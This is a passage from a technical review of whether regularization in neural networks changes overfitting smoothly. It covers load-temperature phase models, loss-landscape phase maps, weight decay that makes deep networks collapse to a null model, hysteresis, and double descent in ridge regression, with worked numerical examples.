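Martin and Mahoney conclude that for some amounts of data and training noise, a network is in a phase where it "can't not overfit". The random-label experiments don't establish this, because they covered only a few settings. Martin and Mahoney also acknowledge in a footnote that many other controls have an effect similar to early stopping, which largely contradicts the claim that only early stopping works.

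Some regularization setting therefore does prevent overfitting. Becker and colleagues' results support the more useful claim, that some setting prevents it while still letting the network learn, for at least one large network with 10% wrong labels. But this second claim isn't true in general. It can't hold with fully random labels, since there is nothing to learn, and in Rice and colleagues' adversarial training no weight penalty removed the overfitting without hurting performance too much. Whether a useful setting exists depends on the data, the regularizer and the kind of error one wants to reduce.

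## Do trained networks show sharp boundaries between good and bad generalization?

Martin and Mahoney base their claim that a network can be in a phase where overfitting is unavoidable on a deliberately minimal model of training, which they call "very simple deep learning." It treats the network as a black box whose generalization depends on only two quantities, a load α and a temperature τ. They propose that deep networks, like some one-layer networks, have jumps in test error, and that adding label noise or stopping training early can move a network across one.

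### The two-parameter model

If m training examples include m_rand with random labels, the load is

α = (m − m_rand)/N

where N is the network's effective capacity. Randomizing 10% of the labels lowers α by 10%, because the capacity stays about the same. The definition is loose, though. Martin and Mahoney argue that N grows with m, since deep networks can fit almost any labels. If N is proportional to m, α depends only on the share of correct labels, and more clean data would leave it unchanged. Yet they also describe α as rising with the amount of data.

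In deep networks, the randomness that τ measures comes largely from training, because each step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples. This makes the weights jitter, much as heat makes particles jitter. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the jitter, so stopping training early leaves the network at a higher temperature. Martin and Mahoney write τ as a function of 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but don't specify the function.

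The first diagram plots training and test error against the load α at temperature τ = 0. At low load, the network fits its training data but has a high test error. As α rises, test error falls gradually, then drops abruptly at a critical load α_c. The second diagram adds τ as an axis. The critical load can depend on τ, so α_c becomes a line that separates two phases. The line may end at some critical temperature, above which test error changes smoothly with α.

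A third diagram shows the effect of adding label noise and then stopping training earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical load α_c is 0.95 at the original temperature τ and 0.85 at a higher one. The network starts at point A, where the load α is 1, and generalizes well. Randomizing 10% of the labels moves it to point B, where α = 0.9 is below the critical load, so test error jumps. Stopping earlier then raises τ and moves the network to point C. The load is still 0.9, but the critical load is now 0.85, so the network generalizes well again.

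Martin and Mahoney conclude that no parameter like λ controls generalization in every phase, and that with the data fixed, the only way to prevent overfitting is to run fewer iterations. But their third diagram includes a second path where the remedy is to train for longer. Also, only τ can help within the model by construction, because the model has two parameters and the data fix one of them.

The conclusion also contains little about weight decay, though Martin and Mahoney note in a footnote that penalties on the weights provide a form of temperature control. If so, changing the penalty strength λ can move a network across the boundary, just as early stopping can. The existence claim would then still hold, but the smoothness claim would fail at the boundary.

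The diagrams are schematic. Martin and Mahoney report no experiments and calculate no boundary for a deep network, and they warn against broad claims about realistic networks. Their indirect evidence is an earlier histogram of how many network configurations have each level of loss. They argue that it resembles a model from physics in which very few configurations lie just above the lowest energy, which is also what makes test error jump in the ±1 perceptron. From this they conjecture that "every" deep network behaves this way. But the histogram shows loss, not test error, and test error rose only gradually as researchers randomized more CIFAR-10 labels.

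The model makes one prediction that researchers can check directly. In the overfitting phase, training should have a huge number of separate solutions available, with high loss barriers between them. L random binary labels allow 2^L possible labelings, and Martin and Mahoney picture each labeling as having its own basin.

### Mapping load and temperature

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) tested this picture experimentally in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*. Mahoney is a co-author, so the test is not independent. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at many combinations of width and batch size, with five runs for each. They used width to vary the load and batch size to vary the temperature, since smaller batches make training noisier. They kept the learning rate constant in the main experiment.

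Besides training loss and test accuracy, they measured three properties of the solutions:

- Curvature is how steeply the training loss rises around a solution. They computed it from the matrix of second derivatives.
- Similarity is how closely the outputs of networks from different random starts agree, on blends of training images.
- Connectivity is whether a path of low training error joins two such networks. The researchers fit a curve between the two sets of weights and subtract the error at the point that deviates most from the average of the two ends. If both networks have no training error but the path passes through a point with 20% error, the connectivity is −20. A positive value means that the path contains better networks than its ends, so training stopped short of a good solution.

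These measurements divided the map into four phases.

| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | large | negative (barriers) |
| II | high | large | positive (poorly trained) |
| III | low | small | negative (barriers) |
| IV | low | small | near zero (no barriers) |

Training loss fell more than tenfold between the first two phases and the last two, and curvature also fell there. Yang and colleagues describe this boundary and the one in connectivity as relatively sharp. Similarity changed more gradually, in what they call a "smooth crossover" within phase IV. Test accuracy improved substantially only beyond the connectivity boundary, and it was highest where similarity was also high. So a network could enter phase IV across a fairly sharp boundary, but the remaining improvement toward the best generalization was gradual.

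The largest sudden change was therefore in whether the network fits its training data. The generalization gap probably changes there too, because training error drops, but they did not map the gap.

With 10% of the labels randomized, a band of low test accuracy appeared along the boundary where networks begin to fit the data. Along some lines through the map, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again as batch size or width changed. In narrow networks, the best test accuracy came from small batches that kept the network from fitting everything. This agrees with the step from B to C, since a higher temperature made up for noisy labels, but the result held only with a constant learning rate. In wide networks, the best test accuracy came at almost zero training loss, when the networks fit even the wrong labels, so they didn't need a higher τ to offset the noise.

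The prediction about barriers did well in one respect. As Yang and colleagues randomized more labels, barriers between solutions grew while curvature hardly changed. Two other results fit the model badly:

- Barriers also grew when the researchers added training data. More data should raise α and move the network out of the phase with barriers. Test accuracy did improve, as the model predicts.
- Wider networks generalized better. With the data fixed, widening a network lowers the ratio of data to model size, which should make overfitting worse.

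One could defend the model by taking N to be the effective capacity of the trained network, which need not grow with width. But without a separate way to measure N, it is hard to tell what the model predicts for a wider network.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with weight decay as the temperature and found a similar map. This suggests that changing λ alone can move a network from one phase to another. The similar results for batch size, learning rate and weight decay support treating all three, at least roughly, as versions of one parameter.

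### Do the phases appear in other networks?

*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) extended these maps to about 2,500 trained networks with between 11,000 and 900 million parameters. A model zoo is a collection of trained networks for other researchers to study. Eight of this zoo's 12 parts contain ResNets of two depths trained on four image datasets, and two contain vision transformers. One contains versions of the language model GPT-2 trained on web text, and one contains small networks that learn to solve a physics equation. Most of the grids varied width and batch size, but the grid for the physics networks varied the learning rate and the difficulty of the equation.

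They assigned phases by the same measurements as Yang and colleagues, using relative levels such as "relatively large" curvature rather than fixed cutoffs. All the phases appeared in all 12 parts, though their layout differed. Transformers had a sharp transition at high temperature that the ResNets and physics networks lacked. In the ResNets, lowering the learning rate during training enlarged the well-trained phase and reduced the effect of batch size. The best physics networks had high curvature, contrary to the usual pattern.

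This is good evidence that the taxonomy is widely applicable. It is weaker evidence that the phases arise without special selection, because Schürholt and colleagues chose the ranges so that the known phases would appear. They looked for the boundary cases first and then filled in the rest of each grid. (They also switch the names of the two halves of phase IV. Their definitions call IV-A the half that generalizes, but their results, like those of Yang and colleagues, give the best test accuracy to IV-B.)

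The zoo is also relevant to the existence claim. Among the smaller ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test accuracy ranged from 1 to 67 percentage points, and every network had a test accuracy of at least 29%, where guessing would give 1%. So at least one network had almost no gap and was still far better than a null model. But both width and batch size varied, so a practitioner with a fixed network might not be able to reach such a setting. The networks also trained on randomly altered images, and if the researchers measured training accuracy on those, the true gap would be larger.

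### Using the maps for diagnosis and pruning

Even if the boundaries aren't true discontinuities, they may help explain why a network performs badly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a decision tree for this purpose in *MD tree*. It splits first on training error, then on connectivity, and finally on curvature or similarity. They fixed this order in advance, putting the measurements with the sharpest transitions first, so the tree learns only the cutoffs.

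One task was to tell whether a network's batch size was too large or too small, without knowing the batch size. After learning from 96 networks trained on clean labels, the tree was right for 87.7% of networks trained with 10% noisy labels, about 15 percentage points better than an ordinary decision tree that used training and validation results. A harder task was to decide whether the model's size or its batch size was the more serious problem. After learning from 160 networks, the tree was right 74% of the time, 18 points better than the ordinary tree.

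In one example, two networks needed different fixes even though their errors made them look like similar cases of underfitting. Both had high training error, and their validation errors were 28% and 24%. One had poor connectivity and needed to be larger, while the other had good connectivity and needed a different batch size.

The cutoffs also worked across network sizes. When Zhou and colleagues set the cutoffs for the batch-size task using only networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters, the tree correctly classified 82.6% of a test set that included networks with up to 45 million parameters. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when they added networks with 100,000 parameters. The smallest networks nearly always have barriers between their solutions, so they provide no examples from the well-connected side.

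A network's phase also affects how well it can be pruned, which means removing many of its weights after training so that it takes less computation to run. Schürholt and colleagues found that networks in phase IV often kept more of their accuracy after losing most of their weights, while some underfitted or poorly connected networks deteriorated quickly. Merging the weights of two separately trained networks also worked badly when there was a barrier between them.

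### Named phases without a jump

The change between named phases of trained networks can be gradual. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 with nine batch sizes from 500 down to 2. They examined the spectrum of each large weight matrix W, meaning the distribution of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. If W contained independent random numbers, these eigenvalues would in theory form a single bulk with a sharp upper edge. Structure the network has learned appears as departures from this shape.

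At batch sizes of 250 and above, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer looked random. At 100, some eigenvalues began to leak past the edge of the bulk, and at 32 there were clear outliers. With still smaller batches the edge itself decayed, and at a batch size of 2 the spectrum had a long, heavy tail. Test accuracy generally rose as the batches became smaller. Changing only the batch size took the network through five spectral types, but Martin and Mahoney report that the spectra "vary continuously" between them. They classified the spectra largely by eye.

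They attribute the better accuracy to a kind of regularization that small batches produce by themselves. But batch size also determined how many steps the network trained for. With 50,000 images and 100 passes through the data, a batch size of 500 gives 10,000 steps, and a batch size of 2 gives 2.5 million. The weights may therefore have looked random at large batch sizes partly because they had moved less from their random starting values. Training accuracy also fell at batch sizes above about 100, which fits this explanation.

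### Is a boundary on a map a discontinuity?

Any quantity that changes smoothly from low to high crosses a cutoff somewhere, so a map that colors each side differently will show a clear boundary. The success of MD tree doesn't settle whether the boundaries are sharp either. If similarity rose steadily with batch size and passed 0.6 exactly where batch size is best, a cutoff at 0.6 would give a perfect diagnosis even though nothing changes abruptly. The tree does use similarity for some of its final decisions, and similarity changes more gradually than the other measurements. Schürholt and colleagues mention a related dispute about language models, whose apparently sudden gains in ability may come from the way researchers measure them.

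The grids are also coarse. In the ResNet parts of the zoo, each width and batch size is twice the one before, which is about seven increases of 10%. If training loss fell tenfold between neighboring points, a steep but smooth power law could explain it, with each 10% change in the parameter lowering the loss by about 27%. A tenfold drop can also be unimportant in absolute terms. A fall in training loss from 0.02 to 0.002 changes the gap between training and test loss by only 0.018.

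The problem with connectivity is that the map would show a visible edge even if the barrier between two networks shrank gradually from 20% to nothing. Connectivity is exactly zero once the whole path between the networks has zero training error, and it can't improve further. The edge where the barrier reaches zero is a kink, as in a second-order transition, not a jump.

Three kinds of evidence would make a better case for a jump:

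- The change should get steeper as width and data grow together at a fixed ratio. The ±1 perceptron's transition is gradual with 20 weights but abrupt with 1,000. The maps instead vary width and the amount of data separately.
- Repeated runs at the same setting near the boundary should split into two groups, one on each side. Averaging over runs, as Yang and colleagues did, hides such a split.
- A network that crosses the boundary while its temperature slowly rises should cross at a different point from one whose temperature slowly falls. This is hysteresis, and it would require changing the parameter during training instead of starting each network afresh.

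None of these maps provides such evidence. The boundary where networks begin to fit all their training data is still the most plausible candidate for a real transition, because it appears in several measurements and theory predicts a transition there. But it is mainly a boundary in training error, so it doesn't by itself show that test error jumps.

### Smoothness near the best settings

Lourie and colleagues provide the best evidence against sharp boundaries. Their image classifier was also a ResNet18, though trained on ImageNet, and the bowl described its validation error well across the best 34% of randomly chosen settings. The search varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs, all of which count as temperatures in Martin and Mahoney's model. So for a fixed network and dataset, validation error seems to vary smoothly across the best third of settings, even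 when several temperatures change at once.

They also retrained the ResNet18 128 times at each of eight settings, ranging from poor to the best. At seven of the eight, the error rates followed a single bell curve, whereas a setting at a jump should have produced two clusters. From the third-worst setting upward, the spread was also roughly constant, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points among the best. Eight settings are a small sample, and the researchers chose them by their error rates without looking for boundaries, so they could easily have missed a narrow one.

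The exception was the worst of the eight settings, where the results did not follow a bell curve and varied much more. Lourie and colleagues note that bad settings are often unstable, and they cite Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's finding that the boundary between settings where training succeeds and those where it fails is fractal-like. If jumps occur, they are therefore most likely among settings that a practitioner would reject anyway. Such jumps would matter for tuning mainly when the best setting is close to the point where training fails.

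## Why can a slightly larger weight decay make a deep network stop learning?

Weight decay pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. The training data pull the other way, but in a deep network their pull on one weight depends on the weights in all the other layers, because the signal has to pass through those too. When all the weights are small, the data pull much less strongly than weight decay does, and the weights shrink to zero. A network can therefore learn well at one value of λ and become a null model at a slightly larger one.

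### A chain of weights

The simplest deep network has one input x, one neuron in each layer and no activation functions. It multiplies x by the weights w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_D, so its output is sx, where s is the product of the D weights. Suppose x² averages 1 and the training data fit best at s = 1. Apart from a constant, the training loss is then (1 − s)², and weight decay makes the total cost

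(1 − s)² + λ(w₁² + … + w_D²)

For a given product s, the sum of squares is smallest when all D weights have the same size. Each weight then has size s^(1/D), so the penalty is λD s^(2/D), and s is the only unknown left.

With D = 1 this is ridge regression with a single weight, and the best s is 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly and never reaches zero. With D = 2 the penalty is 2λs. The best s is then 1 − λ until λ reaches 1, and zero after that, so its slope changes abruptly at λ = 1 but its value doesn't jump.

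With D = 3, let u be the size of each weight, so that s = u³. The cost is (1 − u³)² + 3λu², and its slope is zero either at u = 0 or where

λ = u(1 − u³)

The right-hand side is largest at s = 1/4, where it equals 0.472. If λ is above 0.472, the only solution is s = 0. If λ is below 0.472, there are two nonzero solutions. The larger is a local minimum, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between that minimum and zero.

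Substituting the formula for λ into the regularized loss gives 1 + s − 2s² at the nonzero minimum. The loss at s = 0 is always 1, so the nonzero minimum is better only if s is above 1/2. As λ increases, s falls to 1/2 at λ = 0.397. The best s then jumps to 0, although the nonzero solution remains a local minimum up to λ = 0.472. The table shows s for chains of different lengths. For the last column, training starts at a small λ and continues from the previous weights each time λ is raised slightly.

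| λ | One weight | Two weights | Three weights, best solution | Three weights, λ raised gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As shown earlier for convex models, a unique minimizer can't jump, but at λ = 0.397 the chain of three has two minimizers with the same regularized loss. The jump at λ = 0.472 instead occurs because the second derivative of the training loss along the chain is exactly −2λ there, and the earlier formula for how fast the weights change with λ doesn't hold at that point.

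With three or more weights, s = 0 is a local minimum at every λ above zero. For example, three weights of 0.01 have a product of one millionth, which lowers the training loss by about two millionths, but at λ = 0.1 they add thirty millionths to the penalty. With two weights, the product and the penalty are both quadratic in u, so moving away from zero lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 1.

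The chain of three therefore shows hysteresis. If λ rises past 0.472 and then falls again, plain gradient descent keeps the weights at zero however small λ becomes. Starting weights matter for the same reason. At λ = 0.3, three equal weights have to start above about 0.31 to reach the good solution, but at λ = 0.01 they only have to start above about 0.01. With a small λ, ordinary starting weights or a little training noise would usually keep the network from getting stuck at zero.

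The jump is larger for longer chains. The nonzero solution stops being the best one when s falls to (D − 2)/(D − 1), which is 2/3 for four weights and 8/9 for ten. This happens at λ = 0.27 for four weights and λ = 0.10 for ten. A chain of ten weights therefore goes from fitting the data nearly perfectly to learning nothing, with no stage of moderate shrinkage in between.

### What the jump does to the gap

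Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8, and fitting the training data gives 1 only because of noise. The test error is then (0.8 − s)² plus a constant. Subtracting the training loss cancels s² and leaves a gap of 0.4s plus a constant. With one weight, this gap shrinks smoothly as λ grows, but with three weights, the gap of the best solution drops by 0.2 at λ = 0.397. Regularization therefore does not always reduce overfitting smoothly, even in a model with only three weights.

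The gap is smaller, but the test error is higher, because the part of it that depends on s rises from 0.09 to 0.64. The test error is lowest at s = 0.8, which the chain reaches at λ = 0.19. This λ is less than half the value at which the jump occurs, so a sweep could find it without going near the jump.

If the true coefficient is 0.2, the jump is a more serious problem. The one-layer model reaches s = 0.2 at λ = 4, but no λ gives the chain of three a nonzero s below 1/4, and the chain's lowest-cost solution always has s either at least 1/2 or exactly zero. The relevant part of the test error is at least 0.09 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so this solution is no better than the null model at any λ. The bare existence claim still holds, since a large λ removes the gap, but the useful version fails.

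In this case, only the metastable solutions beat the null model. They do so between λ = 0.44 and λ = 0.47, a range about 7% wide that a sweep doubling λ at each step would probably miss. Training reaches these solutions only if it starts from large enough weights.

### How depth determines the kind of transition

Real networks have many neurons in each layer. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, derived the best weights of wide linear networks with weight decay and random noise in the hidden neurons, such as the noise from dropout. They found that weight decay can create a bad minimum at zero when there is more than one hidden layer, but not when there is only one. (A chain of three weights has two hidden layers.)

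Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, used this solution to classify what happens as λ increases. They look at the lowest achievable cost, penalty included, as a function of λ. As noted earlier, the slope of this function is the penalty term of the best solution. In a first-order transition the slope jumps, and so does the size of the weights. In a second-order transition the slope is continuous but has a kink. Their theorems for networks with one output are as follows:

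- Linear regression has no transition at any λ > 0.
- With one hidden layer there is a second-order transition. It occurs where λ equals the length of the vector E[xy], the average of the inputs multiplied by the label. The number of neurons doesn't affect it.
- With two or more hidden layers there is a first-order transition at some λ > 0, for which they have no formula.

In experiments, the transition came at about λ = 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and at about 0.15 with two. Networks with tanh activations, which are nearly linear for small inputs, showed the same two kinds of transition. The theory may not cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU function has a corner at zero.

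They also prove that at any finite depth the lowest achievable cost can't jump as λ changes, which agrees with Ito and Takeuchi's general result. But the two parts of the cost can jump in opposite directions. In the chain of three at λ = 0.397, the training loss rises from 0.25 to 1 while the penalty falls from 0.75 to 0, so the total stays at 1. Ziyin and Ueda equate a well-behaved minimum cost with λ being easy to tune. That seems too generous, because people tune λ to lower the error on held-out data, which depends on the solution rather than on its cost.

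In the limit of infinite depth, with noise in the hidden neurons, even the minimum cost jumps, and any weight decay λ above zero stops the network from learning. No one trains an infinitely deep network, but the result matches the trend in the chain, where the best solution switches to zero at a smaller λ as the chain gets longer.

Ziyin and Ueda also trained networks with two hidden layers, starting from either large weights (standard deviation 0.3) or small ones (0.01). Over a wide range of λ, one of the two starts got stuck in a worse solution. They report only training losses and weight sizes, so their experiments show that the solution jumps but not what happens to the generalization gap.

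They also propose a penalty that removes the jump. For a network with two hidden layers, it uses the fourth power of the length of the weight vector instead of the square. Near zero, the fourth power is smaller than the product of three weights, so some small nonzero weights always give a lower total loss than zero does. In the chain of three, the best s then falls smoothly toward zero as λ grows but never reaches it. In their experiment, the null solution was no longer the best one even at very high λ, although training could still stay near zero for a long time. The abrupt collapse therefore comes from combining a squared penalty with depth, and other ways of limiting the weights need not cause it.

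### One transition for each feature

A network with several inputs and outputs can lose its learned features in stages. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked this out for linear networks of any depth. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate features, each connecting one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strength η of a feature is the covariance between its two combinations. If the input combinations of different features are uncorrelated, the training objective splits into one independent problem per feature, each with the same form as the problem for the chain of weights.

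Each feature then has its own transition, and the weakest disappears first. With one hidden layer, a feature shrinks gradually and is gone once λ reaches η, whereas with more hidden layers it disappears abruptly. The table gives the values of λ for the three strengths that Ladewig and colleagues use in their examples, with inputs of variance 1.

| Strength η | One hidden layer, feature reaches zero | Two hidden layers, best solution drops it | Two hidden layers, learned feature can no longer survive |
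|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Such a cascade can place the best λ just after a jump, when that jump reduces overfitting rather than causing underfitting. Suppose the feature of strength 0.30 is an accident of the training data, and the other two are real. Apart from a constant, the test error of the best solution for a network with two hidden layers is 0.090 without weight decay and falls gradually to 0.040 just below λ = 0.080. At λ = 0.080 the network loses the false feature, and the test error drops to 0.018 while the gap falls by 0.09. Beyond that point the test error rises again because the penalty shrinks the real features.

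The exact formulas assume unlimited data and matching directions. With limited data, Ladewig and colleagues found that averaging over many training sets makes the transitions look smeared, because they occur at slightly different values of λ in each set. But the averaging doesn't make the transitions in any single set smoother, and someone tuning a network usually has only one set.

Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner found a similar cascade in a nonlinear network (*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, 2025). They trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Starting from a network trained without a penalty, they raised λ in small steps and continued training from the previous weights each time. Error jumped at several values of λ, and at each of the five most pronounced jumps the network lost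 the ability to recognize one or several digits.

Three networks trained from different starting points showed the same transitions, with overlapping curves, and a learning rate ten times as high gave the same result. Ersoy and colleagues attribute the transitions to regions where the training loss curves downward. Weight decay adds upward curvature everywhere, but if λ is too small to cancel the downward curvature, the network can't settle in such a region and has to cross it in one step.

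They don't report the generalization gap. A network that can no longer recognize a digit fails on it in both training and test images, so these jumps lead into underfitting, and the best λ for this classifier presumably lies below all five. Ladewig and colleagues examined the weights from the same experiments and found that they stop matching the linear theory below a λ of about 0.02, where the singular values of the weight matrices no longer appear suddenly. The linear theory is therefore least reliable at small λ, where a network still recognizes most digits.

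### Hysteresis in trained networks

The phase maps discussed earlier lacked two signs of a real jump, hysteresis and repeated runs that split into two groups. *Geometry of Learning* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025) reports both in small networks with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, trained on normally distributed data. When λ was raised step by step, the network kept its good solution up to a higher λ than new networks trained from random weights at each value. Close to the transition, some of the new networks collapsed and others still found the good solution.

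(The paper's abstract assigns first-order transitions to networks with one hidden layer and second-order transitions to deeper ones. The body of the paper has them the other way round, in agreement with the theorem.)

The split matters for the smoothness claim, which is about the average over repeated runs. If the share of collapsed runs grows gradually with λ, the average error also changes gradually, even though hardly any network has an error near that average. Someone who trains only one network at each λ would see results switch between good and useless.

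The paper also measured an MNIST classifier's accuracy on test images and found the collapse to a null model plus four other transitions, so test error can jump as λ changes. But in the smaller experiments, which had two inputs and 10,000 training examples, there was hardly any overfitting to remove, so the gap between training and test error should be close to zero on both sides of the jump.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, describe a case where hysteresis helps. They studied matrix completion, in which a model sees some entries of a table and has to predict the rest. The model is a linear network of L layers, and its prediction is the product of the weight matrices. In terms of this product, weight decay amounts to the penalty

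λL Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

where the sᵢ are its singular values. This is the penalty of the chain of weights, applied to each singular value separately. With more than two layers there can be many local minima, which differ in rank, the number of nonzero singular values. A minimum of too high a rank can fit every known entry and still get the missing ones wrong.

Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on a few random examples at a time, can move the network from a higher rank to a lower one. If it draws entries from only a few columns for a long time, weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. Wang and Jacot prove that for small enough λ and learning rate, the network then never returns to the higher rank. When a singular value is near zero, the gradient from the data is too weak to make it grow back.

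In one experiment, a three-layer network had to fill in the missing entry of a 2 × 2 table whose other entries were 1, 0.25 and 1. The rank-one solution puts 4 there, but the network started with a rank-two solution that put in a much smaller number. With weight decay λ = 0.1 and a high learning rate, it jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. The researchers also copied the network at various times and lowered λ to 0.001 in each copy so that it could fit the known entries closely. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right.

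This experiment did measure error on unseen data, and the jump lowered it. It also shows that the gap can depend on earlier values of λ, since all the copies finished training at the same λ. But Wang and Jacot had difficulty constructing a problem where the jump happened within a reasonable time, and they say the average wait can be absurdly long. And with unlimited training, the network eventually falls to rank one or lower, even if the correct rank is higher.

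### A jump that stronger weight decay removes

Weight decay can also smooth out a jump. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser (1999) studied a student network that learns from a teacher network of the same design, in the thermodynamic limit and at high temperature. In the simplest case, each network is a single neuron with an S-shaped activation function. Its output is bounded, so even a very long weight vector causes only limited error, and there are far more long vectors than short ones. Without weight decay, the randomness in training therefore drives the student's weight vector to infinite length.

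With a weak penalty of 0.001 (in rescaled units), the student has two competing states, one with very long weights and high test error, and one with weights about as long as the teacher's and low test error. The low-error state first appears at a rescaled load of 12 and becomes the better one at about 15, but the high-error state persists until 21.6. Simulations with 100 inputs showed the same hysteresis. Once the penalty reaches 0.006, the transition disappears and test error falls smoothly as the amount of data grows.

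Their formula also implies a jump as λ changes. A stronger penalty raises the penalty term more for the long weights, so the low-error state becomes the better one at a smaller load. If the load stays just below 15, raising the penalty slightly above 0.001 should therefore make test error drop abruptly, provided training runs long enough to settle. In the chain of weights, by contrast, the same kind of change destroys a good solution.

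This result is also limited because the gap stays close to zero throughout, as with the ±1 perceptron at high temperature. Another limit is that when the student has several hidden neurons, further transitions appear as they begin to learn different parts of the teacher's rule. Weight decay of 0.006 removes the transition for a single neuron, but the paper doesn't show that it would remove these others.

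### Does the best λ lie near a jump?

Most of these networks are linear or very small, and many of the jumps occur at a λ that nobody would choose. The strongest evidence that the jumps can matter in practice comes from Park, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-Coherent Strong Regularization for Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network, with 15 million weights on CIFAR-100, using more than ten values of λ with three runs at each, and measured accuracy on held-out images.

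With dropout but no weight penalty, test accuracy was 62.1%. It rose with λ to 69.2% at the best setting. The network still learned well at λ = 0.001, but at 0.002 its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing, so the useful values of λ were just below those that stopped it learning. Park and colleagues don't give the training accuracy. If the network fitted nearly all its training images at the best λ, as such networks usually do, the collapse also cut the gap between training and test accuracy from about 30 points to zero.

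Doubling λ from 0.001 to 0.002 is a much larger change than the 10% in the smoothness claim, so these two values alone don't prove a discontinuity. But the training curves suggest that there is little in between learning and failing to learn. In the networks that learned, the gradient of the training loss grew about a hundredfold within a couple of epochs. At λ = 0.002, it shrank exponentially until the penalty accounted for almost the whole update.

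The explanation is the same as for the chain of weights. The gradient of the loss for one layer contains the product of the weights in the other layers, so when all the weights shrink, this gradient shrinks much faster than they do. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks only in proportion to the weights. A network with more layers should therefore collapse at a smaller λ, and Park and colleagues found this pattern in versions of VGG with 11, 16 and 19 layers trained on images of house numbers. These networks use ReLU activations, so the collapse isn't limited to the smooth activations covered by the theory.

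Park and colleagues prevented the collapse by leaving out the penalty for the first five epochs and then applying it at full strength. The network then learned at λ = 0.002, and its weights stopped shrinking after about 20 epochs. A good solution therefore existed at this λ, but the original runs had failed to reach it from small starting weights. With the delay, the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 71.0%. A network that fails at some λ may only need time to learn something before the penalty starts, so its failure doesn't show that the penalty is too strong for the task.

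Park and colleagues deliberately left out normalization layers, which can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights. Their results therefore apply more directly to older designs than to networks like the ResNet18 that Lourie and colleagues tuned.

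## Is there always a single best regularization strength?

Test error can have two separate minima in the regularization strength λ even when nothing changes abruptly as λ varies. Ridge regression is the clearest example, because its generalization gap provably changes smoothly with λ.

### A sum of U-shaped curves

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, derived a formula for the test error of ridge regression with independent features and far more examples than features. Let feature i have standard deviation sᵢ (its scale) and true coefficient θᵢ, and let v be the noise variance divided by the number of examples. Ridge regression then shrinks the coefficient by a factor pᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ), where λ is the earlier ridge strength divided by the number of examples. The test error in excess of the unavoidable noise is approximately

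Σ [sᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² + v pᵢ²]

Inside the brackets, the term with (1 − pᵢ)² is the error from shrinking a real effect, which rises with λ. The term with v is the error from fitting noise, which falls with λ. For each feature, these errors add up to a U-shaped curve. But a sum of U-shaped curves can have several minima if the curves reach their lowest points at different values of λ.

Suppose one feature has scale 1 and true coefficient 1, another has scale 0.01 and true coefficient 100, and v = 1. Both features matter equally for prediction, because scale times coefficient is 1 for each. The last column gives the expected gap from the earlier formula, which here is 2v times the sum of the shrinkage factors.

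| λ | Error from the feature of scale 1 | Error from the feature of scale 0.01 | Total excess error | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

As λ falls from a very large value, the model learns the large-scale feature and test error drops to 1.5. By λ = 0.01 the model also fits the noise along that feature but has learned almost nothing about the small-scale one, so the error is nearly back at 2. The error drops to 1.5 again as the model learns the small-scale feature, then returns to 2. This is double descent in λ, and the two minima contradict the single-minimum claim. The existence and smoothness claims still hold, because the gap grows steadily and smoothly throughout.

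Yilmaz and Heckel show that the best penalty for a single feature is v/θᵢ², which doesn't depend on the feature's scale. Here the best penalty is 1 for the large-scale feature and 0.0001 for the small-scale one. Giving each feature its own penalty reduces the excess error to 1.0, a third below the lowest that any single λ can achieve.

Double descent therefore arises when small-scale features have large coefficients, not from unequal scales alone. If both true coefficients were 1, both curves would be lowest at λ = 1, whatever the scales. When two features contribute equally, as here, a second minimum appears once one feature's variance is about 14 times the other's.

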